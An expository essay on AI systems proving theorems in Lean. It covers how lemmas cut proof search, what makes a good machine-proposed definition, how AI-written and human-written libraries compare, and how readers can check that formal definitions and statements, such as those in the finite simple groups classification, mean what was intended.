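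A third approach looks for lemmas that mathematicians already use without writing them down. *MathlibLemma* (2026) calls these folklore lemmas and searches for ones that Mathlib lacks. This is more modest than conjecturing new facts, but a missing routine lemma can delay a formal proof as much as a missing deep one.

### Why lemmas pay

Suppose a prover can choose from 10 tactics at each step and the proof takes 8 steps. A blind search, which tries every sequence, may have to go through 10⁸ of them. A correct lemma exactly halfway leaves two proofs of four steps each, so the search has at most 2 × 10⁴ sequences to try, which is 5,000 times fewer. The prover could therefore try up to about 5,000 candidate lemmas, running the full search for each, before it had tried as many sequences as the blind search. Fast tests that eliminate false candidates, such as quickcheck, raise this limit.

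In general, with b choices at each step and n steps, trying k candidates for the halfway lemma pays as long as

k × 2b^(n/2) < bⁿ, or k < b^(n/2)/2.

How much a lemma reduces the search depends heavily on its position. In an 8-step proof, a lemma right after the first step leaves seven steps to find, so it reduces the search only about tenfold. Several well-placed lemmas reduce it more, as the table shows for a proof of this length.

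| Correct lemmas, evenly spaced | Sequences to try, with 10 choices per step | Sequences to try, with 2 choices per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000,000 | 256 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 32 |
| 3 | 400 | 16 |
| 7 | 80 | 16 |

The right-hand column is closer to how a strong language model works, since it rarely gives more than a few tactics a substantial probability. With two choices per step, a halfway lemma in the short proof saves only a factor of eight, and guessing eight candidate lemmas would use up that gain. So as models get better at choosing tactics, they need fewer lemmas for short proofs. But in a 40-step proof with two choices per step, a halfway lemma cuts the number of possible tactic sequences from about a trillion to about two million.

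This may be why competition problems no longer show whether a prover should plan its lemmas in advance. *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that Logical Intelligence's prover solved every problem in the current PutnamBench, with about 18 lemmas per proof and at a cost of $74 per problem on average. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists four other systems that had also reported a perfect score by the end of September. The agent h1 did almost as well, even though it imposes no plan on the model.

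Lemmas can also make the finished proof shorter. Without a lemma, its proof has to be repeated everywhere the lemma would have been used, so a lemma saves little if it is used only once and more if it is used many times. For example, suppose a rule says that x + 1 has some property whenever x does. Applying the rule twice proves a lemma about x + 2, applying that lemma twice proves one about x + 4, and so on. Twenty such lemmas, each with a two-step proof, carry the property from 0 to 1,048,576. Without them, the proof has to apply the rule 1,048,576 times.

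Logicians call the step that brings in a lemma a cut. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved the cut-elimination theorem, which gives a procedure for removing every cut from a proof in first-order logic. Lemmas are therefore never strictly necessary there, but proofs without them can be much longer. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found families of theorems that have short proofs with cuts, but whose shortest cut-free proofs grow in length like a tower of powers (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) that gets taller from one theorem to the next. A tower of five 2s is a number with 19,729 digits. These theorems are specially constructed worst cases, and most lemmas save far less. Still, they show that more computing power can't replace lemmas in general.

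The two benefits call for different lemmas. A lemma that makes a search easier only has to divide one proof in a good place, and it may be too specific to reuse. To shorten a proof, a lemma has to apply in many places, so it usually has to be general. The lemmas in the doubling example work because they hold for every x.

### True, used, reusable, illuminating

A good lemma should at least be true. The kernel confirms this once there is a proof, but a false lemma can waste a lot of work before then. Random testing takes little effort when a lemma is about numbers or lists, but it is little help with the geometry behind Fermat's Last Theorem, which agents running Anthropic's model Claude proved in Lean in August 2026. In that run, other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes an agent that approved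 a lemma because it believed one could cancel multiplication by a number r from both sides of an equation between maps. Another agent objected. The lemma failed for much the same reason that two angles on a circle can agree after doubling but still differ by half a turn.

According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the agents proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof used about 29,500 of them, or 97%. Work from failed attempts earlier in the project made up about 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting boilerplate.

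But the figure leaves out every statement that the agents refuted, rewrote or gave up on before proving it, so it doesn't measure how often their ideas succeeded. A high share was also likely from the start, because agents mostly posted a statement when some other proof needed it. And a proof can use a lemma it doesn't need. On the seventh day, the number of theorems in the proof fell because the agents had changed how its parts fitted together, and the new version no longer used some theorems that were still true.

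Reuse was much poorer. Besides the main theorems, the proof files contain about 533,000 helper lemmas, roughly 18 for each theorem. Claude reported in an assessment two weeks after the run that about two in five theorem statements in these files repeated, word for word, a statement in another file. One basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. Many of the main results were also special cases, just strong enough for this proof, whereas Mathlib's convention is to prove a general statement once.

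To prevent such duplication, Prove2Me, the platform the agents used, instructs them to search for an existing theorem before posting a new one, and it credits anyone whose statement other proofs later import. This system doesn't cover helper lemmas inside a proof file, so agents had little reason to share them. A prompt can discourage duplication among these lemmas, though. The planning prompt in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) instructs the model to "reuse or generalize an existing lemma rather than adding a near-duplicate".

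Whether a lemma is illuminating is the hardest thing to measure. In Huang's proof, the lemma about the labelled matrix shows where √n comes from, since √n is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. None of these provers has a score for how illuminating a lemma is. Zhang and colleagues use proof length as a stand-in, though a short proof isn't always clear. Their system's proofs were about half as long as those of a comparable agent.

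*Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) prompts its model to judge a plan by "Lean implementation complexity, not mathematical elegance". An agent made a similar choice on the ninth day of the Fermat run, when it had to show that the size of a certain group divides the degree of a function. It noticed that the group moves the function's zeros around in complete cycles, so the number of zeros must be a multiple of the group's size. The agent called this "a beautiful route", but it needed a way to count repeated zeros that nobody had yet proved in Lean, so it went back to its original, more laborious plan. That was probably the right decision for finishing the proof, though a mathematician writing for other people might well have chosen the argument about zeros.

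### Alien lemmas

DeDeo (2024), in *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons*, asks whether machines might find "alien lemmas", which are true and useful but which no person could ever find illuminating. The argument starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's account of how people decide what to try to prove. Someone who wants to prove B and notices that A implies B will ask whether A is likely to be true. Gowers thinks mathematicians answer such questions partly by assuming that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason behind it.

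DeDeo argues that a good reason should at least provide a reasonably short proof. Suppose a thousand-digit even number were not the sum of two primes, contrary to Goldbach's conjecture. Checking every smaller prime would prove this, but there are far too many to list, and the list wouldn't explain anything. Many other truths may also lack short proofs. If NP ≠ coNP, which is widely believed but unproved, the theory of proof complexity implies that there are exponentially many logical truths whose shortest proofs are enormously longer than their statements, and adding a few clever axioms doesn't remove the problem.

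If so, mathematicians may have missed whole areas of mathematics because they were searching for good reasons. A machine left to run for long enough could prove lemmas that no person would have considered. People could then build on these lemmas, much as mathematicians derive results from the unproved Riemann hypothesis, except that they would know the lemmas were true.

DeDeo also sees a serious drawback in such lemmas. Their proofs would lack the internal structure that lets people shorten a proof by inventing a new concept. An alien lemma might open up a field, but its proof would give no hint of how to explore that field. It is also easy to write down truths that are hard to prove but useless.

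The argument is weak where it moves from "many" to "likely to matter". The theorem guarantees at least 2^(εn) hard truths of length n, for some positive ε, out of 2ⁿ possible strings. If ε were one half and n were 100, that would be about 10¹⁵ hard truths among 10³⁰ strings. Mathematicians could therefore almost never meet a hard truth, even though there are so many, and DeDeo leaves open how often they meet one.

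An exponentially long proof is too long for a machine as well as a person, and every prover described above keeps only the lemmas it can prove within a budget. The more realistic possibility is a lemma whose shortest proof runs to millions of lines, which only a machine could manage.

The Fermat proof's 13 million lines are a poor guide to how many new lemmas it contains. About 2.5 million are generated boilerplate, and Claude assessed about a fifth of all lines in the proof files as copies of material found elsewhere. When Rao and colleagues had their agent rewrite ten PutnamBench proofs, it shortened them by 93% to 99%, so a proof may be long only because nobody has tidied it up. Xena's *FLT* (2026) notes that the Fermat proof follows a 1995 exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, so people already understood its main lemmas. The lemmas that worked best in DreamProver's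 library were also mostly well-known theorems.

None of this rules out alien lemmas, because these projects were unlikely to find any. The Fermat agents had a human proof to follow, and competition problems have short solutions by design. AI proofs of results that people had never proved are a better place to look, since no human argument supplied the lemmas. Anthropic mentions AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis as a case where the mathematics itself was new. Good evidence would be a lemma that such a proof needs and that still has no short proof after experts and machines have tried hard to find one.

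Even then, nobody could be sure. DeDeo cites results suggesting that no efficient method can tell whether a truth has only long proofs, so a lemma that looks alien may have a short proof that nobody has found yet. DeDeo's example of a near miss is the bunkbed conjecture, a plausible claim about random networks that turned out to be false in 2024. Its falsity might have been a fact with no manageable proof, but the mathematicians who refuted it found an efficient argument.

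## What does it take for a machine to propose a good definition?

A lemma is true or false, and a proof settles the matter. A definition is neither. In Lean, a definition of the geometric mean could look like this:

```
noncomputable def geomMean (a b : ℝ) : ℝ := √(a * b)
```

The line introduces `geomMean` as a name for the expression on the right. (The word `noncomputable` stops Lean from compiling the function, because a computer can't run Mathlib's real square root.) The inequality between the means can now be written as `geomMean a b ≤ (a + b) / 2`, but it is the same theorem as before. Anyone could turn a proof that uses the new name into one that doesn't by replacing the name with √(a * b) wherever it occurs. Logicians call this kind of addition a conservative extension because it doesn't let anyone prove a statement in the old vocabulary that they couldn't already prove.

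A definition affects how long statements and proofs are, how general the results are, and which lemmas people think of next, but it does not make anything new provable.

### The economy of a name

Length is the easiest of these to calculate. Suppose an expression of k symbols occurs u times, and a definition gives it a name of c symbols. Without the definition the expression takes up uk symbols. With it, the uses take uc symbols and the definition itself takes another k + c, so the saving is

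uk − (uc + k + c).

For k = 12, c = 2 and u = 5, this comes to 60 − 24 = 36 symbols. The definition makes the text 4 symbols longer if the expression occurs only once, but 6 symbols shorter if it occurs twice. In general, a definition shortens the text when u is greater than (k + c)/(k − c).

When definitions build on one another, the amount by which they shorten a text multiplies. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) compares this with decimal notation. Using only the symbol 1, the number 999,999 takes 999,999 symbols. With extra names for 10, 100 and so on up to 100,000, it takes 54, nine of each. The researchers looked for the same effect in Mathlib by expanding every name until only Lean's basic vocabulary remained. The expanded length roughly doubled with each layer of definitions and theorems, yet before expansion the typical entry was 50 to 120 tokens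 long at almost every depth. The longest entry, from algebraic geometry, expanded to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols.

Aksenov and colleagues suggest that compression could also measure how interesting a piece of mathematics is, and so steer AI agents towards mathematics people would value. This measure would be easy for a machine to use, since counting symbols takes no judgement.

### Why shorter isn't always better

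Boilerplate also scores well on this count. If the seven-symbol condition 0 ≤ a ∧ 0 ≤ b occurs forty times in a file of competition problems, giving it a two-symbol name would save 280 − 89 = 191 symbols, over five times as much as in the example above. But there is almost nothing to prove about "pairs of nonnegative numbers", and nearly every proof would have to unfold the name to get at the two conditions inside it.

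There is some evidence that compression is a poor guide to quality in real libraries too. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compared Mathlib with six other Lean libraries. People review every contribution to two of them, CSLib for computer science and PhysLib for physics. AI systems wrote the other four with little or no line-by-line review. One of the paper's many statistics measured compression as the ratio of an entry's expanded length to its written length. CSLib had the lowest ratio and PhysLib the highest, with Mathlib and all four AI-generated libraries in between.

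A shorter definition is sometimes better. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, points out that a definition of a group needs to require only that every element has a left inverse, because one can then prove that it is also a right inverse. Mathlib's definition requires only the left inverse, so anyone who wants to show that something is a group has less to check, and everyone else can cite the lemma about right inverses. But a definition can also be too short. In 1952 Graham Higman and Bernhard Neumann showed that a single equation about division is enough to define groups, though hardly anyone would want to work from it.

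The geometric mean shows how a definition also fixes the level of generality. For positive a and b, the formula

exp((log a + log b)/2)

gives the same value as √(ab). The square root leads naturally to the fact that (a − b)² is never negative, which proves the inequality for two numbers but has no obvious counterpart for three. The formula with logarithms extends to any number of terms by averaging more of them. It also leads to a different lemma, that the average of several logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average, and this lemma gives the inequality in every case. The drawback is that Mathlib sets log 0 to 0, so the formula makes the geometric mean of 0 and 4 equal to 2 when it should be 0. Which definition is better depends on what people will want to prove later, and counting the current uses can't tell them that.

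A good library hides much of this choice. Mathlib, for instance, builds the real numbers from Cauchy sequences, but outside a few files it uses only general properties such as the rules of arithmetic and completeness (roughly, that the number line has no gaps). As Asher and Pellegrino note, someone could therefore replace the construction without changing the rest of the library. A definition works together with the basic lemmas about it, so a machine that proposes a definition must also propose those lemmas.

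### Naming what repeats

Library learning is the most direct way to find definitions that save text. A program starts with a collection of proofs or other programs, compares the expressions in them, and puts a blank wherever two expressions differ. From √(2·8) and √(x·y), for example, it gets the pattern √(□·□). It calculates how much text each pattern would save, turns the one that would save the most into a definition with the blanks as inputs, and rewrites the whole collection using the new name. It then repeats the process on the rewritten collection, where new patterns can include names from earlier rounds.

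DreamProver's "sleep" phase does something similar with lemmas. But we can learn little about definitions from its results or LEGO-Prover's, since both systems were collecting facts to cite rather than new concepts. Aksenov and colleagues also don't identify which names account for the compression in human mathematics. They call this a deep open problem, "tantamount to locating the owner's manual".

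### Writing down a concept that already exists

In autoformalization the concept usually exists already, and the model has to choose how to encode it. This choice can affect whether the resulting code can run. *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) implements an algorithm that learns finite automata, simple machines that read a word letter by letter and accept or reject it. Mathlib's automata stay close to the textbook definition, which suits proofs, but Lean can't compile many operations on such structures. The paper therefore uses a computable encoding so that the program can run, and still uses Mathlib's theorems to prove it correct.

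The best figures on how often models need definitions of their own come from the AutoformBench tasks that Arnal and colleagues set for agents. People wrote the definitions needed to state each theorem, but the agent had to supply any others that the proof required. GPT-6 Astra added at least one definition in 206 of its 281 solutions. Half of the solutions used three or more new definitions, and one used 77. Supporting lemmas and definitions made up 94% of the code that the solutions relied on, and the proofs of the assigned theorems made up the other 6%.

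| Model | Developer | Tasks solved, out of 341 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 281 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 211 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 201 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 181 | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 180 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 179 | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 165 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 152 | 45% |
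| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 150 | 44% |

Tasks that were hard for one model were mostly hard for the others. Astra solved all 25 tasks in high-dimensional statistics but only 11 of the 27 on elliptic curves, and the other models also did far better on the statistics tasks. Arnal and colleagues base their conclusion about supporting material partly on the length of the solutions. The more code Astra needed for a task, the fewer models solved it (a rank correlation of −0.84).

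Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 tasks when it could read the textbook and 200 when it couldn't, so it rarely failed for lack of the informal argument. Still, solutions can be long for many reasons, and the study doesn't separate the difficulty of finding definitions from that of proving lemmas about them.

AutoformBench also accepts any definition that leads to a proof, however awkward. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes a benchmark, built from a logic textbook, that also covers the definitions and checks whether two definitions are equivalent. This is a stricter test, but equivalent definitions can differ greatly in usefulness. For example, the two formulas for the geometric mean are equivalent on positive numbers, but one is much more useful than the other.

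Usefulness is easier to see across a whole library, and the remaining *Lean Census* figures help show it. Mathlib organizes its concepts mainly through type classes. For example, it defines a group once, proves theorems about all groups, and registers the integers as an instance. Lean then applies the theorems to the integers automatically. A library with few instances benefits less from such general theorems. A private declaration cannot be used in other files. The table also shows how often proofs explicitly unfold a definition. Frequent unfolding can be a sign that the definition lacks the basic lemmas it needs.

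| Library | Written by | Instances, share of declarations | Private, share of declarations | Explicit unfoldings per 100 theorems | Text in declarations used exactly once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People | 10.7% | 1.1% | 1 | 31% |
| CSLib | People | 6.2% | 4.1% | 1 | 36% |
| PhysLib | People | 5.4% | 3.4% | 3 | 43% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 3.2% | 14.0% | 1 | 42% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 2.7% | 17.2% | 1 | 37% |
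| Atlas | AI | 1.2% | 37.1% | 14 | 61% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 0.8% | 18.7% | 10 | 51% |

Two of the four AI-generated libraries match Mathlib on unfolding, and the other two are much worse. The AI-generated libraries have about as many theorems per definition as the human-written ones, with medians of 2 to 5 compared with 2 or 3. So AI systems seem able to supply lemmas for a definition. But all four AI-generated libraries do worse than all three human-written ones at connecting definitions to general concepts and at making them available to other files.

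Seven libraries are too few to show that AI authorship is the cause, and the libraries also differ in subject, age and purpose. Asher and Pellegrino could partly check the effect of purpose, because Mathlib's community keeps an archive of one-off proofs outside the main library. Those proofs contain many unshared intermediate facts, much like the AI-generated ones. But 6.4% of the archive's declarations are instances and only 3.3% are private, so writing one-off proofs doesn't by itself explain the difference.

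### Inventing a new one

In research, a model may need a concept that nobody has written down. The clearest case is OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released on 6 October 2026 with a Lean version. A unique game is a list of variables with constraints on pairs of them, where the value of one variable in a pair determines the value of the other. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find by guessing one variable's value and following the constraints from there. This method fails when even a few constraints are impossible to satisfy. Roughly, the conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which nearly all the constraints can hold at once from games in which almost none can. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) explains that satisfying many constraints together can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation is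 acceptable.

The proof translates a problem already known to be hard into unique games. To do this it needs a code, a redundant way of writing down a value so that comparing just two places can reveal whether the writing is honest. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, a survey of new devices in OpenAI's release, describes the code that the model came up with. It uses long strings of bits, x, and a decoder C that reads a short string from each. Adding a short string k to x, bit by bit and without carrying, must add k to the decoded value:

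C(x + k) = C(x) + k.

The test also adds random noise a to x. The noise has to meet two demands that pull against each other:

- C(x + a) almost always equals C(x), so an honest encoding nearly always passes.
- Any sufficiently large family of linear functions, which add up chosen bits of x, detects the noise with probability at least 1/8.

A toy decoder shows how this could be possible. Let x consist of a bit k and eleven other bits y₁, …, y₁₁, and let C(x) = k + y₁y₂⋯y₁₁. Flipping y₁ changes the product only when the other ten y's are all 1, which happens once in 1,024 strings, but it changes the linear function y₁ + y₂ every time. This decoder isn't good enough, because a linear function that depends only on k never changes. OpenAI's construction combines quadratic functions in a recursive pattern so that no large family of linear functions can avoid changing in this way. The noise then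 leaves only simple structure to analyse, which an existing theorem of Subhash Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra can handle.

Xie found no earlier version of this code. In 2018, three researchers proposed more complicated tests for the same purpose but couldn't combine them. The model kept the simpler test and changed the noise. The new concept is a small but essential part of the proof, most of which reuses known results. Xie's judgements of novelty are provisional because they rest on AI readings and literature searches that covered 38 of the 372 groups of results in the release.

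The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, had a similar impression. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages in which Moshkovitz called the encoding "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" and "some alien craziness", different from the long code and the short code that experts already knew. Moshkovitz also found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and thought that a proof with a more natural code might still exist.

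Some of the strangeness may come from how the proof was written. Gasarch (2026) reports in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version and got one. If the code still looks bizarre after a clear explanation, it will be a better candidate for what DeDeo called alien mathematics.

Another proof in the release shows more plainly how a definition can be built to make a lemma easy. It refutes Hadwiger's conjecture, which relates the number of colours a graph needs to the complete graphs one can get by merging its vertices. The proof needs a graph in which no three vertices are all unconnected to one another. In a toy version, every vertex is labelled 0 or 1, and two vertices are unconnected exactly when their labels add up to 1, counting 1 + 1 as 0. Three mutually unconnected vertices would give three such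 equations. When the equations are added together, every label appears twice and cancels, which leaves the contradiction 0 = 1.

This toy graph obeys Hadwiger's conjecture because it is two separate complete graphs. OpenAI's model replaced the labels with much richer algebraic data and kept the cancellation, so the lemma still follows almost directly from the definition.

Whether concepts like these are good in the long run depends on whether they are useful elsewhere. In one early example, Xie took a lemma from the release's proof about circuits of depth three and used it to derive a bound for circuits of every fixed depth. But Xie found no new theory on the scale of motives or perfectoid spaces, two frameworks that reorganized large parts of modern geometry and number theory.

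People may find it easier to adopt existing concepts applied to new problems. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI reports that the key ingredients came from algebraic number theory, a long-established field. Avigad and colleagues single out this result as one that improved understanding and that other mathematicians built on.

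### Libraries and one-off proofs

The same seven authors, who include Jeremy Avigad and Kevin Buzzard, apply that standard to formal code in general, writing that "a formal artifact is not worth much if nobody uses it". They argue that nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so a formal proof of it is valuable only for what it offers beyond correctness. People might use it to generalize the result, connect it with other areas or improve the concepts. They expect the 13-million-line AI proof to have little ongoing value of this kind. They also cite a sphere-packing project whose team found it easier to discard AI-generated code than to clean it up.

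Lee illustrates how reusable code can help with a project led by Terence Tao, which formalized a theorem about sets in vector spaces with a bound of 2K¹². Another mathematician later lowered the exponent from 12 to 11, mostly by changing one constant in the argument from 1/9 to 1/8. Because the formal proof already existed, Lee thinks one could formalize the improvement quite easily, with Lean flagging any step that no longer worked.

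Liehr and colleagues reply, in effect, that a one-off check doesn't need good code, because "its only purpose is to compile the theorem". But they also say that quality is paramount in a reusable library, and Avigad and colleagues accept that correctness alone mattered for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, whose written proof was mostly incomprehensible but whose Lean version left little doubt that it was right. The two groups differ mainly in what they want formalization for. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) leans towards libraries and recommends that subject experts guide how people build and maintain them.

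The case for one-off proofs is strong for definitions that appear only inside a proof, but weaker for definitions in the theorem's statement, because people have to read those to know what the theorem means. The statement's definitions are usually a small part of the code. In the AutoformBench tasks that Astra solved, the typical statement relied on 22 lines of definitions and other local code, while the typical proof was 300 lines long. A mathematician could insist on clear definitions for the statement and tolerate almost anything in the proof.

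That works for one theorem but is wasteful for many. The 27 tasks on elliptic curves ran in separate workspaces, so an agent that built a missing concept for one task couldn't use it in the next. Arnal and colleagues propose testing whether agents can recognize what several results have in common and build it once. To do that well, an agent would have to choose definitions that suit theorems it hasn't yet seen.

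## How can anyone tell that a machine-written definition means what was intended?

The Liquid Tensor Experiment was a project to prove a theorem of Peter Scholze in Lean. The theorem states that certain algebraic objects, called Ext groups, are all zero. In a 2022 talk that DeDeo quotes, Johan Commelin, who led the project, described an easy way to cheat: the team could have "defined Ext groups to be zero". The final theorem would have looked the same on the screen and the kernel would have accepted its proof, but Scholze's theorem would have remained unproved. Commelin also worried that a careless definition could have the same effect by accident, and such projects contain thousands of definitions.

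In the post on Xena about AI-written Lean, Kevin Buzzard gives an example with the opposite fault. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, and in essence it reads:

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

But Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A correct version must require a, b and c to be positive.

Lean compiles both the false statement and the empty definition. A false statement has no proof, so attempts to prove it fail and people look for the reason. Definitions that make a theorem trivial are more dangerous, because the proof succeeds, perhaps sooner than expected, and nobody has a reason to look for a mistake.

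### What software can check

Several checks require no mathematical judgement. The first is to compile the code, which can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated area of the computer, because unknown code could in theory delete files. The computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to give him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of RAM. According to Lean's reference manual, a clean compile protects against unfinished proofs and unintentional bugs in tactics.

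The next check is to list the axioms the theorem depends on. Proofs that use Mathlib normally depend on at most three: that two statements are equal if each implies the other, that equivalent elements become equal in a quotient, and the axiom of choice. Any other axiom needs an explanation.

The strictest check described in Lean's manual uses a separate tool, Comparator. The check is meant for cases such as prize competitions, where someone may have a reason to cheat.

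1. A person writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file, the challenge, with `sorry` in place of the proof.
2. Comparator compiles the machine's solution in a sandbox and exports the finished proof as data.
3. Outside the sandbox, Comparator makes the same checks as SafeVerify, the tool that Lea uses: it replays the proof in the kernel and compares the statement and axioms with what the person allowed.

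Comparator can also run a second kernel. Together these checks guard fairly well against kernel bugs and proofs that exploit loopholes in the checking. But they don't compare a definition with what mathematicians mean by it.

### How much there is to read

Someone therefore has to read the statement and every definition it relies on that no trusted person has checked. For Fermat's Last Theorem this takes a minute, because the statement uses only basic definitions from Mathlib. Other statements take far longer. Buzzard mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib just to say what the conjecture is.

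The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem of this kind that machines have already proved in Lean. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) gives the complete list:

- cyclic groups of prime order
- alternating groups on at least five symbols
- sixteen infinite families of groups of Lie type, which come from matrices and similar constructions over finite fields
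- 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no family

Axiom's staff and dozens of AI agents produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The theorem's statement is in Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. According to Buzzard, the file containing it imports over 250,000 lines from more than 900 Tau Ceti files. About 5,600 of these lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups. As of November 2026, Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

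At Tau Ceti, people write the plans and the review rules, while AI systems write and review the code. The rules require reviewers to check for wrong translations and empty statements. The project still describes AI-written definitions as "a priori, untrustworthy" and expects trust to come later, as people and machines prove more theorems about them.

Sometimes the mismatch is much easier to see. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 (13%) where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on Mastodon, believes that the code for the paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem. OpenAI never said that the code covered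 the main theorems, and Buzzard suspects that some of the formalizations were incomplete on the day of release. But the presence of Lean code next to a paper doesn't guarantee that Lean has checked the result in the title.

People can practise reading formal statements. Liehr and colleagues made a game of it in their research group. They asked a language model for two Lean versions of a theorem, one from Mathlib and one with a subtle error, and tried to tell which was which. Links to the original text also help. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (2026) describes a 16-million-line library in which every declaration has a tag pointing to the matching passage of the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page reference on algebraic geometry. The tags make it quicker to check a declaration against its source, but somebody still has to do the checking.

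### Testing a definition

Testing a definition is often easier than reading it. One way is to try it on examples with known answers. The table does this for four possible definitions of the geometric mean of two nonnegative numbers. The mean of 2 and 8 should be 4, and the mean of 0 and 4 should be 0.

| Definition | Mean of 2 and 8 | Mean of 0 and 4 | Is its square always ab? |
|---|---|---|---|
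| 0 | 0 (wrong) | 0 | No |
| ab/4 | 4 | 0 | No |
| exp((log a + log b)/2), with log 0 = 0 | 4 | 2 (wrong) | No |
| √(ab) | 4 | 0 | Yes |

The second definition is nonsense, but it gives the right answer for both examples. The last column is a better test because it covers every pair of numbers. The geometric mean is the only function of a and b that is never negative and whose square is ab. Once Lean has checked a proof that the definition has both properties, a reader can trust the definition without reading it.

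Commelin and Adam Topaz, who also worked on the Liquid Tensor Experiment, call the line between an object's properties and its construction an abstraction boundary. People who use the object need only its properties, as with Mathlib's real numbers. A reader still has to read the formal statements of those properties, but they are usually short and use familiar terms.

The same approach exposes Commelin's imaginary cheat. For any objects A and B, the first in the sequence of Ext groups, Ext⁰(A, B), should be the group of maps from A to B, which isn't zero if there is any map other than the zero map. A cleverer cheat that defined Ext⁰ correctly but set all the other Ext groups to zero would fail on Ext¹(A, B), which should have one element for each way of building a larger group from A and B. If A is the group with two elements and B is the integers, there are two ways, so Ext¹(A, B) should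 have two elements. The Liquid Tensor team published a test suite with the proof so that others could experiment with the objects in the theorem and see whether they behaved as they should.

DeDeo compares this to how scientists study a black box. Scientists run experiments and look for the best explanation of the results, whereas two mathematicians who disagree about a concept can argue until they agree on what they mean. The comparison fits well when the tests are a list of examples, but less well when they include properties that only one object can have, because passing those tests proves that the definition is right.

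Hypotheses need a separate test. A lecture at VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi, uses the claim that every prime greater than 2 is odd as an example. A bad translation replaces "greater than 2" with "equal to 4". Lean accepts a short proof because no prime equals 4, so the theorem applies to no number. Finding one example that satisfies all the hypotheses rules out this problem.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) proposes a more systematic method, which compares what a formal statement implies, and what implies it, with what one would expect of the original. Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem would fail this test because it implies that 0³ + 0³ is not 0³. A theorem about fake Ext groups would fail because it doesn't imply the expected consequences for real ones.

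### Is a successful proof evidence for its definitions?

Perhaps nobody has checked Tau Ceti's sporadic groups by hand, but Buzzard argues that there is already good evidence for them. Buzzard writes that the proof in Axiom's code is by far the strongest evidence that the classification's Lean statement is right.

In a Zulip Chat Archive discussion (2024), Buzzard said that the sporadic groups should be easy to define, for example by listing a few permutations that generate each one, though proving anything about them would be much harder. Two permutations of eleven points are enough to generate the smallest sporadic group, M₁₁, which has 7,920 elements. If an agent got one entry wrong, it would probably define a much larger group, because most pairs of permutations of eleven points generate either all 39,916,800 permutations or exactly half of them. M₁₁ would then be missing from the list,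 and because it is a finite simple group, the theorem would be false and no amount of computing could prove it.

Other mistakes would not show up in the proof. On the project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, states the theorem in one direction only: every finite simple group is on the list. A theorem of that form can still be proved if the list includes groups that don't belong on it.

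| Mistake | Effect on the theorem | Would the proof reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The list omits a sporadic group | It becomes false | Yes |
| A typing error turns M₁₁ into another group | It becomes false, because M₁₁ is missing | Yes |
| The list includes an extra group that isn't simple | It stays true and is just as strong | No |
| An entry allows any subgroup of a matrix group | It becomes trivial | No |
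| No group satisfies the definition of "simple" | It becomes empty | No |

The fourth mistake changes only a word or two, but it ruins the theorem by making it provable in a few lines. A family of Lie type should contain particular groups of matrices, not all their subgroups. Every finite group is a copy of some group of matrices over a finite field, so an entry that allowed subgroups would cover every finite group.

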